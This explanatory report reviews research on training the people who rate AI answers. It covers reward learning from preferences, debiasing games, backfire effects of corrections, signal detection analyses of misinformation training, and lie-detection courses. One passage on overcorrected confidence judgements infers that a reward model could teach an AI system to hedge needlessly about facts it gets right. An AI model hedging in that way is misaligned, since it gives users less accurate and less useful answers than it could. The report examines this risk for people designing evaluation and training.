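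The researchers acknowledge that the training also had less room to help, because untrained people already followed regret in 73% of their choices in the new game. That can't fully explain the result, since 73% is well short of the 86% that the other group reached with partial return. Fatigue may not fully explain it either, because the average rating of 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. The experiment had ten people in each group, too few to settle the question.

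The successful result also calls for some caution. The statistical tests counted each choice as a separate observation, although each person made 50, so they provide weaker evidence of how other people would respond than the number of choices suggests. In the original game, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, mostly for poor understanding or attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. They checked understanding after the task, so the training may have affected who remained.

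More importantly for real projects, the trained groups were reminded of the rule by the question they answered. For each pair, the researchers asked them which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score, while they asked the control group which path they preferred. Changing the question without any training raised agreement with partial return by 10 points, so the reminder may explain part of the 26-point gain in the new game. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a rule to a new case when reminded of it, but not that they would remember to apply it unprompted.

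The training also corrected no false belief about the world. Everyone learned the true value of coins, moves and the goal, and the trained groups also learned a rule for turning those values into an answer. People could follow the rule without being convinced by it. In the original game, those trained in partial return rated how often they agreed with it at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. This fits the experiment with Elfie, where instructions seemed to shift feedback partly without changing the measured belief. A clear rule may sometimes improve ratings even if evaluators keep their misconception, but the evaluators would then have to keep following a rule they think is wrong.

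### Better answers, worse reward

In the original game, people trained in partial return followed the rule much more closely than the control group, but the rewards learned from their choices produced good driving less often. The paper concludes that all the training improved the learned rewards, although its summary of results marks this case as worse.

The likely reason is the selection of clips. Partial return depends on differences between totals, so a method that uses it can't always distinguish a loss from a gain. Adding 2 points to every move turns a loss of 1 point into a gain of 1. Two clips of three moves each both rise by 6 points, so the difference between them stays the same and the new rewards fit people's choices just as well. But a vehicle that gains a point with every move should keep driving and never reach the goal. Comparisons in which one clip ends sooner than the other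 can rule this out, and the researchers suspect they had too few of the right kind. When they added 50 and used the rule itself to choose the answers, the learned rewards produced good driving more often.

The mismatch also went the other way. In the new game, training in regret did not make people follow regret more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to good driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices. The researchers do not explain why. A developer who trains evaluators should test the resulting system too, because higher agreement with the intended rule doesn't guarantee a better reward model.

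### Bias training after two and three months

Another way to change later judgements is to teach people about general errors in reasoning. Morewedge and colleagues tested this with a 30-minute video and a computer game that took about an hour. In their first experiment, both covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what you already think), the habit of explaining behaviour by personality instead of circumstances, and the belief that you are less biased than other people. Players searched for a missing neighbour, made decisions that tended to bring out these biases, and then got personal feedback and practice. The researchers randomly assigned 243 people to the game or the video, and 196 completed a follow-up two months later.

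| | Before | Straight after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for recognising biases, game | 36 | 59 | 48 |
| Score for recognising biases, video | 35 | 69 | 51 |
| Reduction in bias, game | – | 46% | 35% |
| Reduction in bias, video | – | 19% | 20% |

The video taught people to recognise and name biases better than the game did, but the game reduced the biases more. A developer who used only the recognition test would have chosen the video. People also forgot around half of what they had learned about recognising biases, while most of the reduction in bias remained, so a lesson can still affect people's judgements after they lose the ability to explain it.

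The training carried over to problems it had not covered. The game taught three types of problem involving confirmation bias, and the tests included three more. Immediately after training, people had improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on both sets. Two months later, they were still 0.24 standard deviations above their starting scores on the taught problems and 0.65 above on the others, with no clear difference between the two sets after adjusting for starting scores. In a second experiment on three other biases, the effects lasted three months and the video worked almost as well as the game.

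These figures compare people with their own earlier scores. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes later experiments by Rhodes and colleagues in which people who watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later, though the training games had a larger effect. Everyone in Morewedge's follow-up also knew that the test was linked to the training.

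### A decision that nobody called a test

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that clue. Business students at HEC Paris signed up for a session of the same detective game. Separately, in a regular class, they worked on a case in which they had to decide whether their motor-racing team should race or withdraw. The syllabus did not mention the case, different staff ran the two activities, and nobody connected the two.

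The researchers adapted the case from one modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Racing looked attractive unless the engine was likely to fail. A chart of the temperatures at which engines had failed showed no clear pattern by itself. Students had to compare it with a second chart, of races without failures, to see that failure was almost certain in that day's cold weather. A student who wanted to race and looked only at the first chart would have found little reason not to.

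Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The difference is 13 percentage points, or about one better decision for every seven or eight students trained. Most trained students still chose to race. The paper describes them as 29% less likely to do so, but its percentages show a reduction of 19%.

The researchers did not assign students to sessions at random, so better decision-makers may have signed up for earlier ones. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for grades, work experience and a short reasoning test. Among the 94 students who played the training game within three days before or after the case, 48% of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 73% of those who hadn't yet. These checks make a selection effect less likely but can't rule it out.

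The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among students trained up to 11 days before the case, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those trained six or seven weeks before. The researchers found no clear difference between these groups. But only 57 students were in the group trained earlier. The gap between them and the untrained students was 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24, so the training may have kept much of its effect for seven weeks or lost it entirely.

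The trained students may also have just become more cautious. They wrote fewer arguments for racing but not clearly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, the key to the case. The researchers doubt this explanation because differences in confidence did not account for the result. However, withdrawing was the right answer in the only case they used, so a student who had become wary of every risk would have appeared to weigh evidence better. A second case in which racing was right would have shown whether the students had become more cautious or better at weighing evidence.

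### How much other evidence there is

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that measured the effects of training against biases at least two weeks later, or tested whether those effects carried over to realistic behaviour outside the training. They screened 52 studies and found 12 that met their criteria. All 12 measured how long the effects lasted, mostly over eight to twelve weeks, and most found that some benefit remained. Only the racing study met their criterion for transfer, which required researchers to measure behaviour in a different, realistic setting without telling participants they were being measured. The team concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions.

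That conclusion seems right, but it reflects a shortage of studies more than repeated findings that training failed. The review excluded research that tested people on new problems of a similar kind, and its search terms would have missed work on better decision-making that did not mention bias. The review also understates the racing study's result by treating 19% as the share of students who showed transfer and calling that number low. The figure is the relative fall in wrong decisions, and nobody knows how many students applied the training.

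Korteling and colleagues also suspect that students learned a "trick", such as looking for contrary evidence when testing a hypothesis, without changing their underlying way of thinking. A trick might be enough for a developer. If evaluators on a project mainly overrate long answers, a habit of checking one claim before choosing would help even if they remained biased outside the project. The habit would be less useful if the same misconception took a form they didn't recognise, such as trusting an answer because it lists many sources.

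A developer could copy the racing study's main advantage by adding unmarked test comparisons to evaluators' ordinary work. The longer answer should be wrong in some of them and right in others. Trained evaluators who had only learned to distrust long answers would do better than untrained ones when the longer answer was wrong, and worse when it was right.

### Newer trials with AI answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial closer to evaluators' work, in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop had not covered. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, and half of the suggestions left out important information.

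Pupils who had attended accepted 52% of the incomplete suggestions, against 67% in the other group. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on the quality of the question. Their own final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

The workshop barely changed what pupils said about AI in a questionnaire, and those responses did not predict how they used the chatbot. So a questionnaire can mislead in either direction about whether training worked. But which classes attended depended on timetables, and the groups may have differed in scientific ability. The researchers also asked pupils at each step whether to use the suggestion and whether the answer was correct, which is more prompting than an evaluator would get in an ordinary comparison.

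Training can also change the behaviour it targets without stopping the underlying error from affecting results. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and how to prompt it before they used a model's advice on a ranking task. The training made the model less likely to repeat a user's wrong ranking, but users' mistakes still spread into its advice over the conversation and made their final results worse. An evaluator who asks a chatbot to help check an answer could similarly mistake their own misconception, repeated by the chatbot, for a second opinion.

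## When correction strengthens a false belief

Training meant to correct a misconception might leave evaluators believing it more strongly than if they had never been corrected, which psychologists call a backfire effect. For some years this was a popular argument against correcting false beliefs at all. Most later experiments have failed to find the effect, though none tested people who rate AI answers.

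### What counts as backfire

Imagine that evaluators rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they believe that longer answers are more accurate, and that an uncorrected group averages 60 on every test. The corrected group might produce any of these results:

| Result | Average belief right after the lesson | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Partial effect | 40 | 40 |
| Relapse | 40 | 60 |
| No effect | 60 | 60 |
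| Backfire | 70 | 70 |

Only the last row meets the strict definition of backfire, because it is the only one where belief rises above the uncorrected level. Without a starting measurement, researchers can easily mistake relapse for backfire. For example, Ferrero and colleagues described it as backfire when the practising teachers became keener on myth-based methods, but *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* disputes that label because there was no starting measurement.

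Some researchers also use the word for other kinds of harm. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, for example, uses it to describe people becoming worse at judging honest content after training.

### Why a correction might backfire

One proposed cause is that the correction threatens the reader's identity. People who read something unwelcome may argue against it in their heads and end up with more reasons for their old belief than they started with. An evaluator whose friends all think that the MMR vaccine causes autism might respond to a refutation text by recalling stories that seem to support the claim.

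Correction could also backfire by making a myth more familiar. People tend to judge a claim more true when they have met it before, even once, so a lesson that repeats a myth could strengthen belief in the myth more than belief in the truth. Familiarity may also help corrected myths return.

A correction might also fail because it involves a task that is too difficult. Trainers sometimes tell people to list reasons they could be wrong. Someone who struggles to think of a fourth may conclude that few exist and that their original belief was sound.

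### The Iraq experiment

The evidence for identity-driven backfire began with *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), which tested 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest in 2005. The students read a mock news article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. All the students then said how far they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before the troops arrived.

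Among conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13%. The result for conservatives fits the strict definition, but there were only 33 of them, so the 95% interval for the 32-point rise runs from roughly zero to 65 points. The researchers' analysis, which used all the students and a seven-point political scale, gave clearer evidence that the effect depended on politics. The statement may have contributed to the effect because it claimed that Saddam had hidden the weapons, which gave conservatives a way to explain why nobody had found any.

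The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler tried again with 197 students and a simpler question. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that the weapons existed. Whether the article came from the *New York Times* or Fox News made no clear difference. They suggested that conservatives might have come to care less about the war, or that the new wording might have mattered.

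*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) tested for backfire on the polarised issues where it should be most likely. Poynter (2016) reported that the first draft covered 36 issues and 8,100 people and found backfire on one issue, the Iraqi weapons again, where the result depended on the wording. The final version, published in 2019, describes five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, in which no correction backfired. If the corrections had done nothing, one test per issue at the usual significance level would have produced about one apparent backfire by chance (52 × 2.5% = 1.3). *Processing political misinformation* also reports two experiments in which belief in false political claims stayed below its starting level after a correction.

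Nyhan has since put less emphasis on backfire. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) writes that backfire occurred in two of the five original experiments and calls it extremely rare in practice. By then, Nyhan and Reifler had worked with Wood and Porter on a study that corrected a claim by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

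Nyhan thinks political myths persist mainly because corrections fade, politicians keep repeating the claims, and fact-checks don't reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A developer can largely solve the problem of reach by requiring every evaluator to take the course.

### How an unreliable question can imitate backfire

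Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reviewed the reported cases of backfire and found that 81% relied on a single question. Backfire appeared in 37% of single-question measures but 8% of measures with several questions.

A single question is often unreliable, in that the same person gives different answers on different days, and this can make a successful correction look like a harmful one. Take a group that averages 6 on a belief scale from 0 to 10, and a person in it who scores 2. Part of that low score is probably luck, so the person's next score will tend to be closer to the average. If r is the correlation between the two tests and scores spread equally widely on both, the expected second score is

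6 + r × (2 − 6)

The expected score is 2.6 with a reliable question (r = 0.85) and 4.4 with an unreliable one (r = 0.40). A correction that lowers belief by 1 point would reduce these scores to 1.6 and 3.4. On the unreliable question, belief would then seem to have risen from 2 to 3.4, although the correction worked. An uncorrected group would reveal the error, because its low scorers would rise further.

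This kind of drift cannot explain the Iraq result, since Nyhan and Reifler measured belief once and compared randomly assigned groups. Small subgroups are a more likely explanation. In their review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues say that reports of identity-driven backfire come almost entirely from subgroups, which differ between experiments. One experiment found it among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, another among Republicans with a strong interest in politics. If researchers check ten unrelated subgroups in which a correction does nothing, they have a 22% chance of seeing at least one apparent backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also describe how Haglin used the same methods and questions to repeat a vaccine experiment that had shown backfire, and found none.

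Comparing different studies can't prove that unreliable questions cause apparent backfire. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation directly in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, on 21 false claims that ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite is mostly meat. About half the participants read corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. No claim backfired more among corrected people than among uncorrected ones. Apparent backfire was most common on the claims that uncorrected people rated least consistently (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and backfire).

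Neither how important a claim seemed nor how strongly people had believed it predicted backfire, although the identity explanation implies that both should. But the team did not seek out committed conspiracy believers, and a sample of ordinary online workers may contain too few of them to show how correction affects them.

### Myths that people had never met

The worry about repeating myths goes back to an unpublished experiment by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, described in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences*. People read a flyer that set out myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later they misremembered many of the myths as facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had never seen the flyer. But when Cameron and colleagues later tested the same flyer, they found that a week after reading, misconceptions had fallen most among people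 who saw myths and facts together and least among people who saw only facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports another failure to reproduce backfire from vaccine myths, in a study that used several questions per measure and tested people after one week.

Familiarity should do the most damage when a correction is the first a person has heard of the myth. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, using claims that few would already know. Some participants saw only the claim with the word "FALSE" and no explanation, which gave them little to remember except the myth. A week later, they answered questions that tested whether they reasoned as if the claims were true, then rated how much they believed them.

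In the first experiment, these people relied on the false claims slightly more than people who had never seen them (5.40 against 5.06 out of 10), but they did not believe the claims more when asked directly. Rating an AI answer is closer to reasoning from a claim than to stating a belief in it, so developers should worry about this kind of harm. The difference did not recur in the second, larger experiment, where the scores were 4.99 and 5.01, and the three experiments together provided evidence against a backfire effect.

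The bare correction initially lowered these newcomers' reliance on the claims to 3.65, but that benefit was also gone after a week. People who saw the claims with no correction relied on them more a week later (5.51), so repeating a myth without denying it carried the clearer risk.

Autry and Duarte reported that corrections presented without the original claim backfired. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests that the odd wording of those corrections was responsible, but the study did not vary the wording to test this.

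### Asking for too many counterarguments

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) describes a different sort of harm. It examines hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and most learned who had won. Some then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won, a standard exercise for reducing the bias. In the second experiment, all 79 students estimated how likely the result would have seemed if they hadn't known it.

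| What the students did | Average probability of the result |
|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 48% |
| Learned who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned who won, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Learned who won, listed ten alternatives | 68% |

Knowing the winner added 10 points, and trying to think of ten alternatives added another 10. The second increase is backfire by the strict definition, because the comparison group knew the result but did no exercise. The first experiment, with 56 students, had no such group. Students in the ten-alternatives group listed fewer than nine on average and found the task harder. The researchers believe these students took the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed, but their later ideas may also have been less convincing. Listing two alternatives did not clearly reduce the bias compared with listing none.

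There are good reasons not to rely on this result. Each group had only about 20 people. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another researcher questioned statistical patterns in his data. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports eight retractions, including one of a paper on how easily thoughts come to mind, but does not name the 2002 paper among them. Sanna and Schwarz's *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports a similar effect, which disappeared if people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, but it is not independent support because Sanna worked on both papers.

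The proposed mechanism is also in doubt. In the original experiment, people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves less assertive than people who recalled six. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) describes a failed attempt to reproduce this result with 661 people. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that selective publication could account for all 200 significant results in a meta-analysis that had favoured the effect.

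Asking people for a single alternative may be harmless or even useful. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) had 112 online workers and 166 students each explain how a study could have turned out differently, and found little hindsight bias. They speculate that the exercise removed the bias, but the experiments can't confirm this because every participant did the exercise.

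### Which myths belong in a course

If evaluators respond like the people in these experiments, fear of backfire is a weak reason to leave a common misconception uncorrected. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) likewise advises communicators not to hold back corrections for fear of backfire. Applying this advice to evaluators is an inference, but a fairly safe one for a belief such as "longer answers are more accurate", which few people would treat as part of their identity. It is less safe for an evaluator with a strong personal commitment to the vaccine myth, because a group can improve on average even if a few people in it become more convinced.

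Myths that hardly any trainees hold are a different matter. To see how much the risk might weigh, take the small effect from the first experiment on obscure claims at face value, as a rise of 0.34 points among people new to the myth. Assume too that the correction lowers belief by 2 points among those who already hold it. If p is the share who hold it, the group's average belief falls only when

2p > 0.34 × (1 − p)

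which means when p is above about 15%. The 2 points are invented, and the 0.34 did not replicate, so the true threshold is probably lower. A stronger reason to leave rare myths out is that they take up time and attention for little lasting benefit. A trainer could instead send the correction only to evaluators whose answers reveal the belief.

Trainers have to quiz people to find out which myths are common, but a quiz full of false statements also exposes people to those myths. Giving the correct answers immediately afterwards should reduce the risk of reinforcing them. If a comparison group must go without answers until a later test, the trainer can correct its members after that test. Exercises in self-criticism could ask for one or two reasons against a belief instead of ten, which has no downside even if the finding behind this precaution is wrong.

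A developer who still suspects backfire could test for it by assigning the correction at random and asking several questions about each misconception. Before looking at the results, the developer should define which evaluators count as firm believers, and then compare how corrected and uncorrected believers rate the same AI answers.

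## When training makes evaluators more suspicious but no more accurate

A lesson can do harm without strengthening any false belief if it teaches evaluators to distrust good answers along with bad ones. The business students who trained before the racing case may have become more cautious in this way. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, provides separate measures of accuracy and suspicion.

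### Measuring accuracy and suspicion separately

Suppose an evaluator reads AI answers one at a time and flags those that seem flawed. Flagging a flawed answer is a *hit*, and flagging a sound one is a *false alarm*. The theory assumes that each answer gives the evaluator an impression of how flawed it is. Impressions of sound answers form one bell curve, and impressions of flawed answers form another of the same width, centered higher on the scale. The curves overlap, so some sound answers look worse than some flawed ones. The evaluator flags every answer that looks worse than a threshold.

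Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An evaluator who can't tell flawed answers from sound ones has a d' of 0. An evaluator with a high c flags only answers that look very bad, and one with a negative c flags answers readily.

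An evaluator who flags 60% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones has a d' of 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. Suppose that after a course on common AI errors, the evaluator flags 75% of flawed answers and 34% of sound ones.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged (hits) | 60% | 75% |
| Sound answers flagged (false alarms) | 20% | 34% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.09 | 1.09 |
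| Threshold (c) | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Accuracy if 10% of answers are flawed | 78% | 67% |

A test made only of flawed answers would show a gain of 15 points, but the evaluator is no better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. If 10% of 1,000 answers are flawed, the evaluator now catches 15 more flawed answers but wrongly flags 126 more sound ones. Accuracy would improve only if more than about 48% of the answers were flawed. The same arithmetic applies to any course that teaches people to look for faults, including courses on spotting AI-written text.

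A lower threshold can still be useful. If missing a dangerous medical answer is more than about eight times as bad as flagging a sound one, the 15 extra catches justify the 126 extra false alarms. But a developer might get the same result just by asking evaluators to flag anything doubtful.

Hits can rise more than false alarms even when accuracy hasn't improved. An evaluator who went from flagging 29% of flawed answers and 5% of sound ones to flagging 60% and 20% would have gained 31 points on hits and only 15 on false alarms, but d', which measures how well the evaluator tells flawed answers from sound ones, would be 1.09 both times. Estimates of d' for one person are also rough. With 50 flawed and 50 sound test answers, a measured d' of 1.09 has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.6, so a developer would do better to compare groups of evaluators.

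### Games about misinformation

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied signal detection theory to five earlier papers on two online games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players run a fake news operation and learn six manipulation techniques, such as emotional language and conspiracy theories, by using them. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Both games aim to inoculate people against misleading messages before they see them. Earlier researchers had found that players trusted fake news less after playing and concluded that the games helped people spot it. But some of these researchers had left ratings of true news out of their main analysis or out of the paper entirely.

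Participants in these studies rated news items on seven-point scales. The reanalysis treated each point as a possible threshold and measured how well people told true items from fake ones, without assuming that ratings follow bell curves. The measure is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. In one experiment, it rose from 73% to 75% among people who played *Bad News* and from 70% to 71% among people who played Tetris.

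Across all the experiments, the ability to tell true news from false improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and 0.09 in the control groups, a difference of 0.08 that could easily be due to chance. The tendency to call news false rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 in the control groups, a statistically clear difference of 0.41. This suspicion may not last. In one experiment, players were no longer clearly more suspicious nine weeks later than before the game, but in another, where players took repeated tests, the change persisted for 13 weeks.

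The largest study, with more than 13,000 players, did show a slight gain in discrimination. But its two true items were about Brexit and Donald Trump's plan for a border wall, and people already rated them 6.1 out of 7 for reliability before playing. Even someone who had become suspicious of all news would have had little reason to doubt them. The fake items were more obscure, so their ratings had more room to fall.

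Modirrousta-Galian and Higham offer two explanations for the added suspicion. Players may have judged the evidence the same way but wanted more of it before trusting an item. The tests might have encouraged this, since most contained far more fake items than true ones, though the *Go Viral!* tests had equal numbers. Alternatively, players may have learned to notice techniques that true news also uses, such as emotional headlines. They would then have gained a real skill, but one that did little to help them tell whether a story was true.

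### Replies and new experiments

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that four student teams in Canada repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with new tweets and more true ones. The game lowered the 353 participants' belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51, but did not change how well they told the two apart.

Defenders of the games have replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but points out that the data all came from the same extended research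 group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake news with unrealistically obvious signs of being false, combining them doesn't remove it.

The choice of test items can also make training look better than it is. An experiment in India found a moderate improvement in discrimination (0.45) after people played the game *Bad News*, but everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and reversed the order of the two sets for about half of them. They found no clear improvement, though their study was too small to detect a very small one.

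Practice with feedback may help. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), whose team included the creators of the game *Bad News*, tested this in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In one version of the exercise, people who had finished the game rated headlines and named the manipulation technique, if any, in each. They then learned whether their rating was right and which technique the headline used. In two randomised experiments with 512 people in total, those who received feedback were better at recognising both real and fake news a week later than those who had only played the game.

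The team also added feedback exercises to the public versions of two games, where discrimination improved mainly because players got better at recognising real news. This suggests that feedback reduced unwarranted suspicion, but the team compared players from different periods instead of assigning them at random. The gains were also small. Seabrooke and colleagues report that in the three *Bad News* surveys, discrimination improved by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations among players who had feedback.

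Feedback doesn't always make people more accurate. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) had some of their 282 participants practise telling true news from fake with feedback. Others played *Bad News* or had no training, and afterwards the groups did not clearly differ in their ability to tell the two apart. Still, a course has to include sound answers for evaluators to find out when they have rejected one by mistake.

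### Training people to detect lies

Studies of lie detection also test whether training helps with good cases as well as bad ones. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained and untrained people. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy improved by 0.42 on lies but only 0.06 on truths, an effect that could be due to chance.

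The trainees became more accurate on lies and, on average, no less accurate on truths. This suggests that they became somewhat better at telling the two apart and also readier to say "lie", since suspicion alone should have lowered their accuracy on truths. But the results for truths varied widely, with accuracy clearly falling in three of the studies and clearly rising in six. These differences may be partly due to what the courses taught people to look for.

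| What the course taught | Effect on accuracy for lies (95% interval) | Effect on accuracy for truths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of lying (6 studies) | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.73) | −0.05 (−0.23 to 0.12) |
| Signs of honesty (4 studies) | 0.25 (0.01 to 0.48) | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.03) |

The equivalent for AI evaluators would be to teach the signs of a sound answer, such as a source that supports the claim, as well as the signs of a flawed one. However, all the courses on honesty taught people to examine what the speaker said, which generally worked better than teaching them to watch gestures or listen to the voice. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from focusing on the speaker's words.

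Courses lasting 5 to 20 minutes had no detectable effect on overall accuracy in four studies, while those lasting 21 to 60 minutes improved it by 0.39 in seven studies. The courses also differed in other ways, so making the short ones longer might not have helped. Feedback on whether a judgement was right had a small effect (0.19), which almost disappeared when the team left out one unusual study. Such feedback doesn't tell trainees which clue misled them, whereas Leder and colleagues also told people which manipulation technique a headline used.

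There may also be a limit to what any course can achieve. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, another meta-analysis, concludes that people rarely rely on the wrong clues and do badly mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike. An evaluator who can't check whether a court case exists has a similar problem, because an invented case can look much like a real one. Urging that evaluator to be more careful will probably lead them to flag more real cases too.

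### When a warning about confidence goes too far

A course might correct the misconception that a confident answer must be accurate by warning evaluators that language models can be confidently wrong. The warning is true, but some evaluators may overcorrect by concluding that confident answers are usually wrong and marking down correct ones. If confident answers on the project are no less accurate than cautious ones, the course has replaced one misconception with another. Players of *Bad News* may similarly have learned to distrust techniques that true stories also use.

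The effect on training data depends on whether evaluators have become suspicious of everything or only of confident answers. Most reward models learn from comparisons, and an evaluator who trusts both answers less by the same amount will still prefer the same one. In the usual signal detection model, someone with a d' of 1.09 picks the sound answer over the flawed one about 78% of the time, whatever their threshold. But an evaluator who is suspicious only of confident answers will trust the more confident one less, which can change which answer they prefer.

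For example, suppose that evaluators at first choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 80% of the time, however confident either sounds. In the logistic formula for reward models, this is a lead of 1.39 points. After the course, when both answers are correct, they choose the confident one only 35% of the time, which amounts to a penalty of ln(65/35), or 0.62 points. If the penalty is the same in every comparison, it has these effects:

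| Comparison | Correct answer chosen before the course | Correct answer chosen after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer wrong, cautious answer right | 80% | 88% |
| Confident answer right, cautious answer wrong | 80% | 68% |

An end-of-course test containing only confident mistakes would show an 8-point improvement, even though evaluators had become 12 points less accurate when the confident answer was right. In this example, the course improves overall accuracy only if the confident answer is wrong in more than about 59% of such comparisons. On a project where that is true, some suspicion of confidence would be justified.

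A reward model fitted to these choices would probably learn the penalty, because confident wording made an answer less likely to win. If half of the evaluators had overcorrected and the rest were indifferent to confidence, the penalty would shrink to about 0.30 points. Developers who trained a system to score highly on this model could end up with one that hedges about things it gets right, for example by saying that Paris is "probably" the capital of France. This is an inference from how reward models work. None of the experiments on news or lies trained a reward model or tested people who rate AI answers.

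General suspicion causes a different problem when evaluators judge answers one at a time to test a system. Suppose the evaluator from the first example judged one version of a system before the course and another version after it, and 10% of the answers from each version were flawed. The evaluator would flag 24% of the first version's answers and 38% of the second's, so the developer might wrongly conclude that the system had got worse.

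A developer could detect either problem by giving trained and untrained evaluators the same mix of sound and flawed answers, written in both confident and cautious styles, and calculating d' and c separately for each style. General suspicion would lower c for both styles, while overcorrection would lower it mainly for confident answers. If the developer also tests evaluators before the course, half of them should see the two sets of answers in the opposite order, so that an easier second set is not mistaken for better judgement.

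## What rater training achieves in workplaces, clinics and examinations

Managers score their staff, senior doctors score trainees' work with patients, and examiners mark essays and speaking tests. Like AI evaluators, they judge complex performances against a written standard. Many do so for months or years, so researchers have been able to test whether training makes them more accurate and how long the benefit lasts. The comparison with AI evaluators is imperfect, because these raters usually have slightly different ideas of what good work looks like, rather than one shared false belief that a trainer could refute.

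### Teaching a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, is meant to replace those private ideas with a shared one. A typical session for people learning to rate managers takes about 45 minutes. The trainer defines each dimension, such as decisiveness or sensitivity, and describes behaviour that deserves a high or low score. Everyone then watches a video of a manager who does some things well and others badly, and scores the manager on each dimension. The trainer writes the scores on a whiteboard, the group discusses them, and the trainer explains which score experts consider right for each dimension and why.

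Training probably works better if trainees commit to a score before they see the experts' score. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which examiners engaged less with an example performance when they already knew the experts' score for it.

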